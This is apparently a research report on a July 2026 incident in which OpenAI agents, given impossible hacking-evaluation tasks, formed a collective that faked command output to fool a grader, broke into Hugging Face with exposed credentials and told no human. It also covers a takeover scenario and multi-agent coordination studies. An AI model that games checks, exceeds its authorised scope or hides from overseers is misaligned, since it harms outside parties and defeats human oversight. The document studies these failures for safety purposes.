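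Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and no team could have read everything in six days, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, which may have made the collective look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

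GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them. Their message counts come from simple pattern-matching. The broad chronology is more reliable than the judgments, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's selection of the eleven leading coordinators. OpenAI's report independently confirms much of the sequence, but OpenAI has an interest in how people see the incident, and the investigators' task did not include checking that report.

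Even a perfect record wouldn't show how much the coordination helped. During the period studied, the agents never found the general method of fooling the grader that they were looking for. Wijk and colleagues think the collective reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. But they say it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Nobody has run the same agents with the same budgets but no board, which would settle the question.

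### The four tests

The collective kept one goal for about five days. Most agents on the board wanted to pass a task they couldn't solve, even when they disagreed about how to do it. But this was an easy test of whether short-lived agents can keep a shared goal, because each agent got that goal from its own assignment. A newcomer would have had it even if every earlier message had vanished. The agents never had to use the board to preserve a goal that the developers hadn't assigned.

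The evidence that the agents built on earlier work is much stronger. The reports from the grader and the attack on Hugging Face both depended on results that passed through several agents, and later agents could use those results without repeating the work.

In this incident the agents replanned by themselves, which the human-led software projects could not demonstrate. They gave up failed experiments, appointed new owners and changed their methods. But they didn't discover that the strict grader was imaginary, a discovery that would have made most of their plans unnecessary. They did try to find out more. The successor hoped that a volunteer's program would report whether its answer had passed, but as far as the investigators could establish, no report came.

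The collective also continued when members were replaced, though it was much less active after 12 July. OpenAI supplied the replacements by launching more agents on 10 and 11 July, and it also provided their computing budgets. A collective that had to recruit its own members and pay for its own computing over several years would face a problem these agents didn't.

Many of the agents ran for days, so a few of them could oversee a large part of the work. The successor kept coordinating for about two days. OpenAI also found that the longer it allowed agents to reason, the more likely they were to join the board. The incident is therefore better evidence about collectives whose members last for days than about those whose members last an hour. With hour-long runs, five days of work would have taken about 120 generations of agents, and each generation would have had to find the board, learn its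 conventions and catch up on the work before contributing.

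## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: what the agents wanted

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so researchers can investigate why they cooperated and whether they had to share a misaligned goal to do so. Wijk and colleagues had the reasoning of about 1,300 agents, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty verbatim excerpts.

A model's written reasoning can omit or misstate what drives it, but there is some reason to trust it here. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, so the models have had little pressure to make it look good. The agents also put great effort into falsifying the record of their commands but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the grader wouldn't see it.

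### A passing score

Each agent's instructions named one flaw in one program and said the agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible. An agent given one of these tasks could only give up or cheat, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up.

The agents believed that the grader would check how each of them had found its flag, and would look for the flag's first appearance in the run's record. An agent that had already seen its flag therefore considered itself "poisoned", because even a convincing fake solution would come too late in the record. It wanted ways to make a fake solution look real and to erase the evidence that it had seen the flag before.

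Neither aim depended on which program an agent had to attack. A way to fool the grader would have helped every stuck agent, whereas a solution to one task helps only the agents with that task. Agents with different tasks could therefore work on the same projects without anyone persuading them to adopt a new goal.

Whether this goal was misaligned depends on how we describe it. OpenAI wanted its agents to pass, so in one sense they were pursuing the goal it had assigned. But OpenAI was testing whether they could exploit the named flaw, and the instructions ruled out other methods. Passing by deceiving the grader was misaligned because OpenAI did not intend that goal and would reject it. The goal was also narrow, since nothing in the published reasoning shows an agent wanting anything beyond the evaluation.

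### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Agents joined the attack in the largest numbers between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 of these attackers and label every reason the attackers gave for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
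| Solutions to their task, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring to see what they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting their target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the collective | 21 |

Agents had between three and four of these reasons on average, and at least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two. In the analysis, the main motive was understanding or reaching the grader for around 60 percent of agents, and finding solutions or other agents' runs for roughly 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues say these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want to read an earlier run to learn how it was graded. They also didn't have time to check the labels in detail. It's fairly safe to say that nearly all of these agents wanted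 something that might help them pass, but the split between motives is less reliable.

OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions. Its technical report says that they tried to cheat by finding answers online. However, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter OpenAI account published the same day, supports Wijk and colleagues' view. It says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because they were worried about the grader.

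The difference matters for prevention. If the agents had wanted only solutions, OpenAI could have removed the motive by keeping solutions out of reach. Agents that want to undermine a grader have a reason to attack anything connected with grading, which could include the systems developers use to monitor their models.

The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials fit Carlsmith's argument that power helps with almost any objective. Their objective was very short-term, but they looked for access that might be useful in some way they hadn't worked out yet. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. JAN183411, which became one of the attack's main coordinators, reasoned that the logs of earlier agents might contain something new and that it had enough budget left to "help broader ecosystem".

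### Help that earned the helper nothing

Explicit trades were rare on the board. In one, two agents each agreed to watch over a tampered file for the other, so that the file would survive if either of them crashed. Far more often, agents posted what they had found and asked for nothing in return. Agents that wanted only their own run to pass would have traded that information or kept it to themselves.

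One agent found a vulnerability and considered whether it had to share the discovery. It noted that nobody had told the agents to help each other and that the board was risky, but it also thought that keeping the discovery from others with their own tasks and deadlines might be unfair. Another agent considered looking into a bug for a peer. It expected no benefit for its own task, but the peer might use the time saved to find something useful to everyone.

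Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any free-riding, such as an agent working only on its own task while encouraging the rest to work on general methods, or trying to get others to solve its task. Some agents stayed with their own tasks, and agents generally preferred work that would also help themselves. But many newcomers joined whichever project needed help without asking what they would get out of it.

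The clearest cases are the agents that set up programs to report on the grader after their own runs had ended. They knew they would never see the reports, and one described its contribution as altruistic. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this, especially since a faulty program could have interfered with its grading.

The sacrifices are harder to interpret because many volunteers were already "poisoned" and so thought they had hardly any chance of passing. One agent, EARLY[big], still had a very large budget when others asked it to end its run for an experiment. It worried about giving up its chance. After another agent told it to go ahead, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another volunteer described a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided the expected benefit to the group was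 greater.

An agent that gave up a one percent chance of passing to help hundreds of others gave some weight to their success, but not necessarily much. Agent 49903 believed it had more to lose. It was over 90 percent confident in the flag it had computed and put the risk from the experiment at more than 10 percent, and it deleted its own reporting program before submitting. The agents were apparently willing to help, but at least some were much less willing when they thought they could pass.

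OpenAI's grader would have accepted a computed flag, so an agent that had the right flag and sacrificed its run gave up an almost certain pass.

### Agents that hesitated

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment. One wrote that the user had authorised attacks only on the target server. Another asked itself whether a powerful method was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it judged that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets.

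Other agents went further but still refused some actions. One had a key that would have let it restart or delete the machines running Hugging Face's services. It decided not to use the key because of the "huge ethical risks", in Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase, but it kept using its stolen Hugging Face credentials to look around.

Discussion on the board once stopped an agent from emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. The agent had found email credentials on a hacked computer, but it wondered whether sending the email would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), so it asked the others for consent or a veto. An agent posting as 38148C vetoed the email, and the first agent dropped the idea. 38148C was apparently the agent that had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and written the first working exploit, so it had been willing to break into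 a company's computers even though it objected to deceiving a person.

Such restraint was rare. More typically, an agent accepted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A person can treat colleagues' behavior as some evidence of what an employer tolerates. But these peers were mostly copies of the same model in the same position, so the agent could learn little from their behavior beyond what it would do itself.

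### Nobody told a person

Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting people to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, at most half a percent of the total, and none did so. Some thought it wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone but didn't look for one. One agent that found a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it posted this on the message board.

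The search could have missed cases. A similar search for faked commands overlooked several, including some by PHASEONE10841, the agent that founded the main board. Even so, more than a thousand agents took part in the board over five days, and many wrote that their actions were unauthorised. If even one had reached a staff member who understood the message, OpenAI might have stopped the attack.

The agents didn't try very hard to hide from people, and most of their deception was aimed at software. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent faked the output of commands. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record shows "SPOOFTEST". The agents developed this technique to fool the grader, and the cases investigators found were small, obvious tests.

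OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. The clearest attempts to mislead people involved Hugging Face. For example, an agent submitted malicious code to one of the company's private repositories and described it as temporary diagnostics.

### Four explanations for the cooperation

Most of the agents had the same kind of task, the same weights, the same training and the same message board. Any of these could explain why they worked together.

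The shared task explains much of the cooperation. If all the agents want to get past the same grader, each gains from joint research even if it doesn't care about the others. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game cooperated for the same reason. But a shared task doesn't explain why an agent would send information it could never use itself.

The agents understood each other easily, possibly because they were copies of one model thinking about similar problems. In the first message on the main board, the sender wrote little more than that a bug had "no consumer" and that it was looking for ideas, and the others understood at once. But copies don't automatically side with each other. When Anthropic gave copies of a model conflicting instructions, they sabotaged each other.

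Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. Serious cases, such as agents passing data to each other, increased during training, while the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant. This habit would explain why agents helped each other without reward, because an agent that has learned to treat other agents as teammates may continue to do so when they have separate tasks. OpenAI's methods can't be the only cause, though, since agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

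The last explanation is that agents tended to do what other agents' messages told them. When JAN183411 asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, other agents reasoned that they should respect this and wait for permission. An agent under pressure to risk its run wrote, "We should obey collective." OpenAI also describes an agent that stopped before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face because it thought real harm to outside systems was wrong. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concludes that agents didn't consistently distrust goals from their peers.

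Not every agent obeyed its peers, and one group kept blocking another's work and ignored its requests to pause. Agents' willingness to follow messages also made the veto of the email effective, so deference to peers can be dangerous or protective depending on which messages arrive.

The incident is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because about 95 percent of the attacking agents came from one research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models can be compared only roughly. In the largest set of transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for traces of the main board, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If about 5 percent of the 700 attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol, then about 30 percent of its agents in this set joined the attack, compared with about 60 percent of the research model's.

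We would expect this if training for persistence and collaboration made agents more likely to join. But GPT-5.6 Sol may have had smaller budgets or reached the board at different times, and the 5 percent is only an estimate. OpenAI also trains its other leading models to collaborate, so GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show how a model without that training would behave.

After the incident, OpenAI built the closest thing to a controlled test, an evaluation that measures how often a model breaks into surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products than with the lighter setup it uses to test research models. The tendency to attack therefore depends heavily on the setup as well as the model's weights. However, OpenAI gives no absolute rates and reports no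 comparable results on helping other agents.

An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could give half the agents on a board tasks that they could solve honestly, so that a way to fool the grader would be useless to them. If those agents still spent their budgets on it, a shared task could not be the reason. Replacing some agents with a different company's model would test whether identical weights matter, and posting the same request with and without a claim of authority would test whether agents defer to authority.

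### Was a shared misaligned goal needed?

The agents shared a misaligned goal in the narrow sense that most of them wanted to deceive the same grader. Each could arrive at this goal alone, given an impossible task and a readiness to cheat, so they didn't need to agree on it beforehand or pass it on to newcomers. In that respect the collective resembled one whose goal comes from the model's weights, except that this goal appeared only because OpenAI had set a particular kind of task.

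But not every member had to hold the goal for its own sake. Some agents worked on projects that couldn't help them, and a quarter of the hundred that joined in the peak hour cited an assignment or a division of labor. A collective needs members like these if only its planner holds the harmful goal, or if the goal is only in its written plan. The evidence is limited because these agents also had a grader to get past. A better test, which the July incident didn't provide, would be a board where one agent wanted something harmful and the rest had no use for it.

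### OpenAI's reading and Cotra's

OpenAI sees the incident mainly as reward hacking made worse by persistence. In reward hacking, a model finds an unintended way to earn a reward. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a vulnerability in the test setup, copied the hidden original into its answer and received a high reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the site gave it no way to set one. It took administrator control of the machine, changed the time directly and was rewarded too. A model that has learned from many such cases will probably try something similar when it can't solve a hacking task.

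OpenAI adds two other patterns, unauthorised communication and agents adopting goals from each other. It calls the incident both a "warning shot" and an outlier that required impossible tasks, persistent models and persuasive messages to occur together. OpenAI has an interest in calling it an outlier, which is the more comforting description. But developers will keep training models to be persistent, and long projects often include tasks that turn out to be impossible, so the combination may not stay rare.

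Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed, though she stresses that this is her personal view. Six months earlier, a typical reward hack involved a single agent editing a test or reading an answer file. Compared with that, she says, the July incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with agents taking over an AI company. She thinks another jump of the same size in the agents' number, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to try hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside the company. She expects leading agents to be capable of this within about six months.

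From there, she argues, the hidden group could bring in newer models, weaken the monitoring and gain influence as the company handed over more of its work. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems. She points out that the July agents made little effort to deceive people and could easily have done more if they had worried about human investigators instead of an automated grader. The next collective might therefore give less warning.

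Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months and doubted that AI would have the means by then. She has since expanded her explanation, and the six months seem to apply only to the first step, the hidden group. Others asked why OpenAI hadn't cut the test machines off from the internet and from each other. Stricter isolation might well have prevented the attack, but it would not have changed what the agents were inclined to do, and most useful work requires agents to have some connection to other systems.

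A better reply is that "rogue" may be the wrong description of the agents. On this view, they were trying very hard to complete a task, and they talked to each other, hid information and influenced the grader to do so. Their recorded motives fit this view well. An agent that wants to pass a test has no use for a hidden group of copies once the test is over, so Cotra's next step requires a goal that lasts longer than any the July agents are known to have had. Her estimate of "more than halfway" is an impression, and such a goal is part of what remains.

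But the reply explains the unrewarded help less well. An agent that cares only about completing its own task wouldn't end its run early so others can learn how the grader works. Some of these agents valued the group's success for its own sake, and a group can last much longer than a test.

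## Whether such a collective would appear gradually or suddenly

Cotra expects the next collective to give people less warning than the one in July. How much warning they get depends partly on what changes. Instances may get better at working together, so that a collective can do new things. Developers may start many more instances, or connect ones that used to work apart. Or instances that could already work together may join a common project.

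These changes can happen at different speeds. In the OpenAI incident, the agents' habit of leaving each other messages built up over months, their number rose within days, and participation in the attack on Hugging Face jumped within hours, though nobody had changed the models.

### A model of survival across generations

A simple illustrative model shows how a small improvement could determine whether a project outlasts the instances working on it. Suppose each instance works for one run and leaves its results in a shared record, where later instances may take up the work, continue it and leave their own results. Let m be the average number of successors that take up an instance's work, and suppose the number for each instance follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events. When m is 1, about 37 percent of instances have no successor. A project ends when no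 instance in a generation has a successor.

Let s be the chance that a project started by one instance never dies out. Each instance has on average ms successors whose own line of work lasts forever, and the Poisson chance of having no such successor is e^(−ms). So

s = 1 − e^(−ms)

When m is 1 or less, the only solution is s = 0.

| Average successors (m) | Still going after 100 generations | Never dies out |
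|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost never | 0% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 1.01 | 3% | 2% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |

The model has a threshold at m = 1, but s rises smoothly from zero there and is roughly 2(m − 1) just above it. Projects also last longer as m approaches 1 from below. The average project involves two instances when m is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. Somebody watching a few projects as m rose would see them last longer, but couldn't tell from the last column when m had passed 1.

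The change at m = 1 is much sharper across many projects than in a single one. At m = 1, every project eventually dies out, however many a company's instances start. At m = 1.01, a single project still nearly always dies out, but if the instances start a hundred independent projects, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one never does, and with a thousand it is practically certain.

The value of m depends on how many instances read a record as well as on their ability. If ten instances read a record and each has a 9 percent chance of taking up the work, m is 0.9 and every project dies out. If the developer doubles the number of readers without improving any instance, m becomes 1.8 and about 73 percent of projects survive.

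A goal lasts only if successors keep it as well as continue the work. Suppose each instance's work passes to 1.2 successors on average, but one in five successors uses the work for something else. Then an average of only 0.96 successors per instance keep the original goal. Because this is less than one, the goal eventually dies out, even though the tools and notes survive. The July incident gave good evidence that tools and methods can last this way, but hardly any about whether goals can.

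The model is too optimistic about a project's survival because it treats successors as independent. Copies of one AI model may all get stuck on the same fault, which would end every branch of a project at once. A person who deletes the record may also end them all. However, a lasting record makes survival more likely, because a dead project gets another chance whenever a new instance finds the record, as happened with OpenAI's message board on 19 July.

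### Agreement without a leader

Instances that work together have to settle many arbitrary matters, such as what to call a file or where to leave messages. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether they can do this without anyone in charge. In most trials, 24 copies of one model played a naming game. A program paired two copies at random and had each pick one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw its last five games but wasn't told it belonged to a group.

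The groups nonetheless settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds of pairings across the group, and groups of 200 took about as many rounds as groups of 24. At first several letters were almost equally popular, and then one quickly took over, even though the model stayed the same.

The researchers then planted agents that always chose a different letter. The group kept its old letter alongside theirs until the planted agents passed a critical share, and then everyone switched. That share was about 25 percent in a comparable experiment with people. Among the models it ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3 to 67 percent for Llama 2, and also depended on the letter. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned one letter without any planted agents.

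Part of the reason is that groups developed preferences that their members lacked, which a developer testing single agents would have missed. Agents choosing between two letters had no preference on their first move but began to lean toward one letter by their third, because they responded differently to mirror-image histories of success and failure.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may only have been reproducing material about such games from their training data. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most recognised a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it, and many predicted that the group would agree. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to the group favorites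 and the tipping points, and knowing the rules of the game does not obviously explain these. The dispute matters less for the question of danger than for social science, because instances that coordinate by drawing on their training data are still coordinating. But the critique is a reason to doubt that groups would agree as easily in a situation unlike anything in their training.

A larger replication supports the main finding but weakens the explanation for it. Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game with twelve fairly small open-weight models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. Ten of them formed conventions, mostly because copies of a model tended to pick the same name from the start. When each agent received the names in a different order, seven of the eight models tested still reached agreement every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as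 long. Planted minorities overturned the convention at 20 percent of the group for two models, 30 percent for two and 40 percent for three. For two other models, even a 40 percent minority did not overturn it.

Seemingly trivial changes to the setup could determine whether the agents agreed on a convention. Agents running an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 never formed one until the instructions described them as self-interested, and then they always did. Agents running Phi-3 formed one in 90 percent of runs when their character was described in a sentence, but in none when the same description was in a table. Newer models may be less sensitive. But a group's behavior can evidently change suddenly without a new model, a larger group or any other change that a developer would expect to matter.

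Which agents can see each other also matters. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 games with 16 agents, each able to play with only three neighbors. In networks made of tight clusters, different parts of the group tended to settle on different letters. Longer memories made these groups settle sooner, but they still split. In another coordination game, *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that most open models couldn't reach consensus unless all the agents could communicate with each other. When agents could message only their neighbors, most of these models did no better than random choice, and sometimes did worse. If this holds for real work, connecting scattered groups to one record that every agent can read could have a much larger effect than adding agents to each group.

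### How large a group can agree

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) looked for the group size at which AI agents stop reaching agreement. Each agent started with a randomly assigned opinion, A or B, and neither opinion was better. A program repeatedly picked one agent, showed it the others' current opinions and prompted it to give its own, until each agent had taken about ten turns.

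Let x be the lead of opinion A, meaning the share of agents that hold it minus the share that hold B. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose A was close to

P(x) = ½[1 + tanh(βx)]

β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When β is zero, each agent picks either option with equal probability. The majority's lead, x, is steady only when x = tanh(βx). If β is 1 or less, the only solution is an even split. Above 1, a stable majority appears and grows quickly as β rises, but without a jump. The split is about 59 to 41 when β is 1.01, 75 to 25 when it is 1.1, and 93 to 7 when it is 1.5.

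Complete agreement requires a larger β. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for a thousand. For most models, β also shrank as the group grew. Beyond some size, β was below the required value and the time needed to agree grew exponentially, so in practice larger groups never agreed.

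De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required β with 1,000 agents. Informal human groups reach about 200. Across the models, the limit grew roughly exponentially with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A few more points might therefore correspond to a limit several times as high, although the trend is based on few models.

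Newer models may have no such limit. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, measured β for six models and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slight majorities perfectly at every group size tested. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9. Itkin counts this as no limit because it is above 1, but by De Marzo's stricter standard, a group with that β would stop reaching complete agreement at about 45 agents. Itkin's estimates for older models differ greatly from the earlier ones (900 agents instead of 80 for GPT-4o), so the exact group sizes are unreliable.

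GPT-4o's β normally fell as the list of opinions grew. In a further test by Itkin, one sentence added to the prompt stated how many agents held each opinion. β then stopped falling, and what had looked like a limit of the model disappeared. Apparently the model had trouble detecting a slight majority in a long list, though De Marzo and colleagues had found no large differences in simple counting tasks and attributed the limit to the social setting.

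Size can also change what a group agrees on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated naming games using choice probabilities taken from four models. Larger groups settled on the same word more reliably. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the favored word won 63 percent of the time in the smallest groups shown, then 72, 98 and 100 percent as the groups grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. For another pair, individual Llama agents preferred one word but groups of six or more leaned toward the other, so a test with five agents would have predicted the wrong result for a thousand.

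Agreement is a modest achievement, though, and AI groups can reach it without being competent. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in 100 groups. In the fairest comparisons, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, but their consensus did not indicate whether they were right. Large collectives might therefore agree on bad plans well before they can carry out good ones, which would give people failures to learn from.

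### Why joining can be sudden

Whether agents join a project can depend on how many have already joined. In the standard model, from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), people choose between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out of it. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must join before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

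Suppose ten agents each join once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The agent with a threshold of 0 joins first, and each agent that joins brings in the next until all ten take part. If the agent with a threshold of 1 is replaced by one with a threshold of 2, the first agent still joins but nobody follows, even though the group is almost identical. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012), a critical essay on such models, also stresses how much can depend on very small differences in thresholds.

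Copies of one model probably have similar thresholds, which can keep a collective from forming on its own. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25 percent. With a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, a few agents join without any encouragement and others follow, until nearly everyone takes part. With a standard deviation of 12 points, participation stops at about 4 percent. If the copies are much more alike, with a standard deviation of 3 points, practically none join on their own, but if something brings in about 23 percent of them, nearly all the rest follow. An orchestrator could bring in that many by assigning the work, and so could a message that many agents read at once.

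A large group of copies could therefore take no part for months and then nearly all join together. The sharp rise in participation in July, from about 20 percent, fits this pattern. But the rise alone doesn't show that agents joined because others had, since the copies may have all reacted the same way to the news that the attack was working.

Developers could test whether agents would join gradually or suddenly. They could restart the same agent from the same point many times, which is impossible with people, and tell it that 0, 5, 10 or 20 percent of its peers have joined. If the share of copies that agree to join jumps between two of these values, the developers have found a tipping point before any real group reaches it. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes experiments with people by Andreoni and colleagues, which showed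 that measurable features of a group can predict its tipping point. Developers could therefore anticipate sudden joining, provided that the agents behave the same way in the test as they would among real peers.

### The case for gradual emergence

A collective that can almost pursue a long-term goal will probably fail visibly. In the generation model, its projects pass through dozens of instances before dying out. Real projects have followed a similar path. An earlier model got only part of the way with Carlini's compiler, and OpenAI's agents misused the company's software store for weeks before any of them attacked another company.

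Ability may also accumulate across many systems at once. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a network of agents, none of them general by itself, that pass each task to whichever agent has the right skills or tools. They expect such networks because cheap specialised agents are good enough for most tasks. The network can do more as companies add agents and tools and adopt common communication standards.

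Economic history gives some reason to expect such a collective to take time to appear. When firms adopted electricity and computers, they first had to reorganise, and measured productivity suffered before it rose. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the network of agents will remain sparse as long as deploying and connecting them is expensive.

A network of this kind isn't yet a collective that pursues one goal for years, because it could do every task that people do and still have no purpose beyond filling its customers' orders. But the more tasks it handles, the less any collective within it would have to build for itself.

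Even if such a collective grew gradually, people might not get a useful warning. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork may not arrive at a clear moment, so people might not recognise it. Early failures are also a useful warning only if somebody understands them. OpenAI's staff came across the agents' messages twice before July, but that did not prevent the attack. If developers repair only the failures they notice, most of the remaining ones will be those they missed.

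### The case for sudden emergence

Employees learn one at a time, but when a developer replaces a model, every new instance changes on the same day. If m rises from 0.9 to 1.5 between two releases, no project lasts under the old model and more than half last under the new one. Some abilities seem to improve in large steps. For example, Mythos 5 did far better than the other models in Anthropic's test of whether groups can use facts that only one member has.

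Such a step looks smaller to the developer, which can test each of the many intermediate versions produced during training. Outsiders see only the releases, so they would see the whole change at once.

A new model may also take over a very large existing workforce. A human organisation has to recruit, train and pay its members, but thousands of AI instances may already be at work with their own computers and passwords, and need only a way to communicate and a reason to do so. Tomašev and colleagues, who don't commit to gradual emergence, describe a version of this. If common standards make it almost free to connect agents, companies might adopt them so quickly that the network grows faster than its safeguards. A better orchestration program could also make existing agents far more capable as a group by dividing tasks and choosing tools better.

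Small technical changes can have large effects on a group's results. In the million-step puzzle, requiring a lead of three votes instead of two would raise the chance of success from almost zero to almost certain. The sentence that told GPT-4o how many agents held each opinion was an even smaller change.

Such a collective might also appear suddenly because long-term pursuit requires several abilities together. A collective that can keep a goal, build on earlier work and replace its members, but can't replan, will get stuck at the first serious obstacle and look much like one that can do none of these things. If a later model can replan, the whole combination appears at once. Today's projects give some warning of this, though. Carlini and Sumner did much of the replanning for their instances, which showed how far the instances could get with that help.

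A collective that suddenly became able to pursue a goal for ten years would still need time to achieve it, even if it worked much faster than people. Meanwhile, it would have to find computers, keep them running and avoid discovery. People could have enough time to intervene before it caused harm, but only if somebody was checking for the ability.

### Observations that would tell them apart

| What might change | Sign of gradual change | Sign of sudden change |
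|---|---|---|
| What a collective can do | Each model, or each stage of training, carries projects through a few more replacements | Projects stall after a few replacements with one model and continue for hundreds with the next |
| How many instances are running and connected | Companies link their agents in stages, and each stage adds a little | One update gives agents that used to work apart a common record |
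| How many join | The share willing to join rises steadily with the share already taking part | Hardly any join below a certain share, and nearly all do above it |

To measure the first row, developers could give successive versions of a model the same long project, replace every instance after a fixed time, and count how often new instances continue the earlier work and keep its goal. This would estimate m directly. Developers would need to include projects without a detailed test suite, since a good suite can preserve the goal by itself. They would also need to repeat the experiment with different numbers of instances, because a result from ten may not hold for a thousand.

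Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring networks that are already in use. They would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether some agents form a stable core that exchanges a lot of information. A steady rise in these measures would support the gradual view. But a lack of change would not rule out a sudden shift, because the monitoring covers only what connected agents are already doing. It would not reveal whether agents with no way to communicate could work together if they were connected.

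The change in the second row can already happen suddenly, since OpenAI could launch tens of thousands of agents in a few days. A developer can also slow it by adding agents in small batches and checking what they do before connecting more. The naming games support the idea that agents could join together suddenly, and the events of July support it less clearly. The evidence on ability is the most mixed. Models have improved steadily at some kinds of group work and in large steps at others. None of these experiments measured how long a group could keep a goal that nobody had assigned to it.
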